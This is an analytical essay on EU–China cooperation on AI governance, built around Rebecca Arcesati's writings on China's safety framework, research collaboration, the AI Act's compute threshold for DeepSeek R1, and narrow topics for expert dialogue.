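Arcesati's evidence shows that Chinese actors took part in global AI standard-setting, but not that they were "driving" it, as she wrote in 2021. She cites the Beijing meeting and Chinese companies' involvement in ethics-related projects at leading standards bodies, but she names no international standard whose content they changed. A host has no extra vote, and a chair is supposed to be neutral. Influence on a committee like SC 42 comes mostly from sending experts year after year with drafts that others are willing to accept, and counting attendees doesn't measure that.

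### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

On 15 September 2025 the CAC announced the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Arcesati calls TC260 China's most influential committee for AI standardisation. The framework's list of AI risks goes well beyond forbidden political content. It includes job losses and a "loss of control over knowledge" about missiles and weapons of mass destruction, which means dangerous knowledge reaching people who would misuse it, not an AI system escaping its operators.

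Companies can ignore the framework without breaking the law, and regulators cannot use it to keep a model off the market. Parts of it could become compulsory later, by the path Arcesati describes. In December 2025, however, she wrote that Chinese research on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) had not yet led to binding standards. She thought that neither China nor the EU had the tools to deal with a frontier model that pursued harmful goals or escaped human control.

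She takes the framework seriously because it agrees with what the party leadership was saying. In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum called for AI oversight and linked the technology to social stability and public safety. State media then published explanations of what the leaders meant. The official summary of the Politburo study session in April 2025 used the words "safety, reliability, and controllability". She infers from these documents that the party "may be moving away" from its early emphasis on censorship.

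The hedge is wise because party documents are good evidence of what officials are now allowed to worry about, but weaker evidence of what they will fund or forbid. The Chinese word in them, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so one call for AI *anquan* can cover biological weapons, hacked models and banned opinions. Officials can therefore add dangers to the list without removing any. According to Arcesati, China's rules on controlling information are binding, while the framework that mentions weapons of mass destruction is not. The party is better described as adding to its early concern than as moving away from it.

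Later statements support that narrower reading. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, from an Australian think tank, grants that Xi "said all the right words" in Shanghai in July 2026 but says China has never lacked rhetoric. The same week, China released an action plan on AI ethics, prepared under the guidance of the industry ministry and others. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* reports that the plan calls for international cooperation on managing risks but also for each country to govern AI to suit its own circumstances.

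A wider official list of dangers had not made the Chinese government willing to slow AI development. Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese officials pushed back that autumn against calls to slow down. Much like their American counterparts, people in China's technology and policy circles were sceptical of the idea but did not reject it outright.

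The longer list also doesn't address the complaint that China's approach entrenches state control and neglects rights. Arcesati made a version of this complaint in 2021, when she wrote that China's government and companies were contributing to a global debate about ethics that avoided crucial human rights questions. She regarded official concepts such as harmony and a "community of common destiny" as part of a political project to keep the regime stable and advance its interests abroad. She picks out two risks from the 2025 framework, lost jobs and the spread of weapons, and a government can fight both without reducing surveillance of its citizens.

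Her inference and Caster's criticism can both be right, because a government may sincerely fear a biological attack and still refuse any check on its power. How much the refusal matters depends on the subject. Experts from China and a democracy can agree on how to test whether a model will provide instructions for making nerve gas without agreeing about free speech. They would find it harder to agree on facial recognition, given how Chinese police use it.

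## What Arcesati recommends to Europe

In 2021 Arcesati advised Europe to engage cautiously with China on AI. She gave much the same advice in December 2025, but by then she was more worried that Europe was avoiding contact than that it was too trusting.

In the 2021 MERICS Monitor, she called engagement "critical" because Chinese AI was advancing rapidly, Chinese companies were expanding abroad and China was becoming more active in standards bodies. She thought Europe and China could work together on safety rules for self-driving cars and on AI's effects on sustainability. But most of her specific advice was protective. She wanted European countries to develop standards with like-minded democracies, set ethical rules for research with Chinese partners, and use the EU's newly reformed export controls to prevent unethical uses of European hardware, software and research. She also wanted the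 EU to hold Beijing to principles it had endorsed, such as the G20's.

Her chapter in di Carlo's compendium four years later deals with frontier AI and omits most of the protective advice, including the calls for export controls and for standards written with democracies. She argues for "selective" engagement and complains that contact with China on AI "is often viewed as taboo". As a sign of the taboo, she mentions that the European Commission presents its cooperation with democracies as the opposite of authoritarian approaches to AI.

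The change of subject explains much of this. Europeans could not stop police surveillance in China by exchanging information with the government responsible, but an AI model that its operators could no longer control would threaten China too. Arcesati is no less critical of surveillance, and the chapter still refers to "egregious human rights abuses". But she also argues that Europe's justified rejection of those abuses became a barrier to almost any engagement, a criticism she did not make in 2021. The emphasis may also reflect where the chapter appeared, in a compendium from an EU-funded project that promotes dialogue between European and Chinese think tanks.

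Arcesati described a more ambitious role for Europe just before the Paris summit of February 2025. In the episode notes to MERICS's *DeepSeek and the upcoming AI Action Summit, with Rebecca Arcesati*, she says France could demonstrate a European "middle way" between the corporate-driven American approach and the more state-driven Chinese one. In December she wrote that EU institutions were mostly left to regulate American and Chinese systems. Europe can still find a middle way in regulating AI, but finding one in developing it would take more European companies at the frontier.

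### Research ties with China

Between those two dates, Arcesati and colleagues found evidence that the protective advice would be hard to follow. In *AI Entanglements*, they counted the AI papers that researchers in Europe and China wrote together from 2017 to 2022. British institutions took part in 47 percent of them and German ones in about 12 percent. Between 2017 and 2021, joint papers grew from around 5 percent of Europe's AI output to around 10 percent, but only from 6 to 8 percent of China's AI output in English. In the UK, the share rose from 11 to 21 percent. About half of the joint papers disclosed their funders, and Chinese funders accounted for roughly 80 percent of those.

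The National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese military's top research and education institution, took part in 1,081 of the papers. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich and colleagues at a Chinese military university published a study on using machine learning to extract data from remote sensing images, one of the tasks an automated targeting system must perform. The totals are weaker evidence than such cases, because they also include medical work and a joint paper doesn't prove that the military used the results.

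They found that export controls, one of Arcesati's main recommendations in 2021, "lack teeth" in this field. EU controls on AI mostly cover hardware and exempt basic research. A compliance officer at one European university told the team that scientists there routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research (with both civilian and military applications) with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services, and that most of it was not basic. A national authority had recently ordered the officer to stop a project with a Chinese defence university because it involved software with military potential, even though the software was not on the control list.

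Arcesati and colleagues concluded that governments could prevent all leakage only by ending collaboration, and even then most European results would be published for anyone to read. Ending collaboration would also hurt Europe, since joint papers are cited more than European ones. They proposed expert bodies to help researchers check their partners, limited screening of staff in sensitive fields, and possibly new controls on some specialised software and trained models. Advice can prevent risky collaborations that the law doesn't cover. A mathematician who develops target-recognition algorithms was about to invite a Chinese researcher who works on killer drones, but dropped the idea after security experts advised against it.

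### Where European and Chinese rules differ

Tom Abram, a French researcher on Chinese foreign policy, describes China's application-by-application AI rules in *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview by the Stockholm institute ISDP. The rules covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022, chatbots in 2023 and the labelling of most AI-generated content in 2025. Abram thinks this approach lets Beijing deal with specific problems early, while the EU's single law tackles broader risks.

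The procedures differ too. The EU requires a conformity assessment for high-risk uses such as recruitment, in which the provider, or sometimes an independent body, checks the system against the law before it goes on sale. China's filing requirement covers only algorithms and models meant for public use. A tool that one company uses privately to rank job applicants could therefore need an assessment in Europe but no filing in China. China's filing system is already running, but *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed its high-risk rules by sixteen months. Arcesati thinks regulators could still compare notes on specific issues.

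Arcesati says European law is badly equipped for a frontier model that pursues harmful goals, because it focuses on applications and on enforcement after the fact. This understates what the AI Act covers, since its conformity assessments take place before a product reaches the market and it sets separate duties for general-purpose models whatever their application.

Arcesati also thinks European officials know too little about China. She says misconceptions about Chinese digital surveillance contributed to the EU's ban on AI-driven social scoring. Many Europeans believed that China used AI to give every citizen a score, although its social credit system consists mostly of blacklists and records on companies. The idea persists even among specialists such as Abram, who says in the interview with ISDP that social scoring has become common practice in China.

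### DeepSeek R1 and the AI Act

Arcesati illustrates a gap in European law with R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Testers found that it handled sensitive internal data insecurely and was highly vulnerable to malicious attacks. Yet it fell below the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Providers of models above that threshold must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

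She writes that R1's "size" was below the threshold, but the threshold measures computation. It stands at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over the whole of a model's training. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and a common rule of thumb gives an estimate for V3's training. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Two of the six go into running the model and four into working out how to adjust it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

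6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This estimate is about a third of the threshold. It leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1, but that stage would have had to use twice as much computation as V3's training to push the total over 10²⁵. If V3 had used all its parameters on every token, the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. DeepSeek's efficient design therefore kept R1 below the threshold, and as developers learn to get more out of each operation, models below a fixed threshold will become more capable. This gap matters more for models like R1 that anyone can download, because the Act exempts open models from most documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

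The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can also change the threshold itself. Arcesati grants that the Act has "some flexibility" but considers the problem unresolved. R1 shows that the threshold can miss an important model, but it doesn't show how the Commission would use its discretion, because the duties on general-purpose models were still six months from taking effect when R1 came out.

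The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

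### Why a broad agreement is out of reach

Arcesati considers major agreements on AI between the EU and the Chinese government "out of reach", partly because their laws differ and partly because China is a major source of cyberattacks on Europe. Several EU governments have attributed attacks to the Chinese state, and Google's security researchers reported in January 2025 that hackers based in China had tried to exploit the company's Gemini model. She concludes that the two sides can do little more about AI-assisted hacking than tell each other their concerns. This is a sensible limit, since a detailed briefing on how Europe detects such attacks would also help the attackers.

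Joint technical work has similar risks. If European and Chinese laboratories tested models together, one country could acquire dual-use technology or learn about weaknesses in systems its rivals have deployed. The US has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, and Arcesati expects this to discourage Europeans from working with the academy.

In the preceding chapter of di Carlo's compendium, the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank, blames politics. Its main example is the video app TikTok. CCG grants that governments have legitimate security concerns about opaque recommendation algorithms, but says all the major platforms have this problem and regulators should not single out a company because of its nationality. It wants independent auditors to test what algorithms do without seeing the source code, and countries to recognise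 each other's data protection rules where these protect people equally well.

CCG is right that rules lose legitimacy when regulators apply them selectively, and the AI Act's threshold meets that standard because it is the same for American and Chinese models. But ownership can itself be a security risk if a government can make a company hand over data or change an algorithm. An audit of the algorithm's current behaviour can't rule out that risk. CCG also calls for reciprocity without mentioning that China blocks Google, Facebook and YouTube.

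### The three recommendations

Arcesati's first recommendation is that politicians openly support exchanges between European and Chinese AI experts. Existing exchanges include the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants declared AI safety a global public good in 2024, and a dialogue between Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* cites a count of twelve Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. British institutions have led much of this work, and Arcesati wants the EU to do more. She welcomed that France's special envoy for AI attended the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

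Arcesati says these dialogues rarely influence policy. She hopes that political support will change this, and she wants to bring together experts who already help shape regulation and standards at home and could bring their conclusions into policy. But the EU can remove obstacles only on the European side. Arcesati notes that the Chinese government strictly controls its experts' contacts with foreign colleagues, so Europeans may hear only what Beijing allows.

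The second recommendation, to invest in expertise on Chinese AI, is the most practical because Europe can do much of it without Beijing's permission. European officials can download many Chinese models and test them in Europe. Arcesati also wants the AI Office and national regulators to talk to the Chinese companies. She thinks the EU has focused too narrowly on whether AI complies with its data protection law, the grounds on which Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in early 2025. Even if regulators hold every model to the same rules, they need people who read Chinese to find out what a Chinese model censors. This is an answer to CCG, which might object to special attention to Chinese products.

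Staffing is the main difficulty. In 2025 Arcesati wrote that the AI Office did not yet have the organisation or money to do what the UK's AI Security Institute does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They said that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computation a developer has used. The R1 estimate depends on such declarations, because its parameter and token counts both come from DeepSeek.

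Her third recommendation is to keep official discussions to narrow topics that carry little risk. She takes these from work on American and British relations with China. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn of two kinds of leakage: spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI, and accidentally revealing what one's own systems can do. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents to find common ground. Arcesati lists five topics without explaining each one, but it is fairly clear why they should leak little:

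- Emergency preparedness agreements. Governments can agree whom to call and what to report after an accident without describing how the model works.
- Funding for research on safety and verification. Each government can pay its own scientists and share only the results it is willing to publish.
- Frameworks for testing and evaluating models. Officials can agree on which dangers to test for and how to report the results, and keep the test questions and the models to themselves.
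- Measures against proliferation. Talks can cover how to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, for example by screening customers, without going into the capabilities themselves.
- Risks and the best ways to assess them. Much of this knowledge is already public, and experts can discuss a type of failure without naming a system that has it.

The third and fifth topics need the most care. A general method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is fairly safe to share, but someone could learn what to ask from the questions in a good test, and the results would show where a model's safeguards fail. Europe risks less than the US by sharing because it develops few frontier models, but that also gives Chinese laboratories less reason to share their own findings. Europe can offer its experience of enforcing the AI Act in return.

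Abram argues more broadly that AI should become a standard subject of cooperation with China, as climate change has been. He tells ISDP that Europe could learn from China's rules on deepfakes and labelling and from its registry of algorithms. He also wants more dialogue on military AI, especially where nuclear weapons are involved. Learning from Chinese rules would fit Arcesati's criteria well, since officials can discuss published rules without revealing secrets, but her 2025 list covers only frontier risks.
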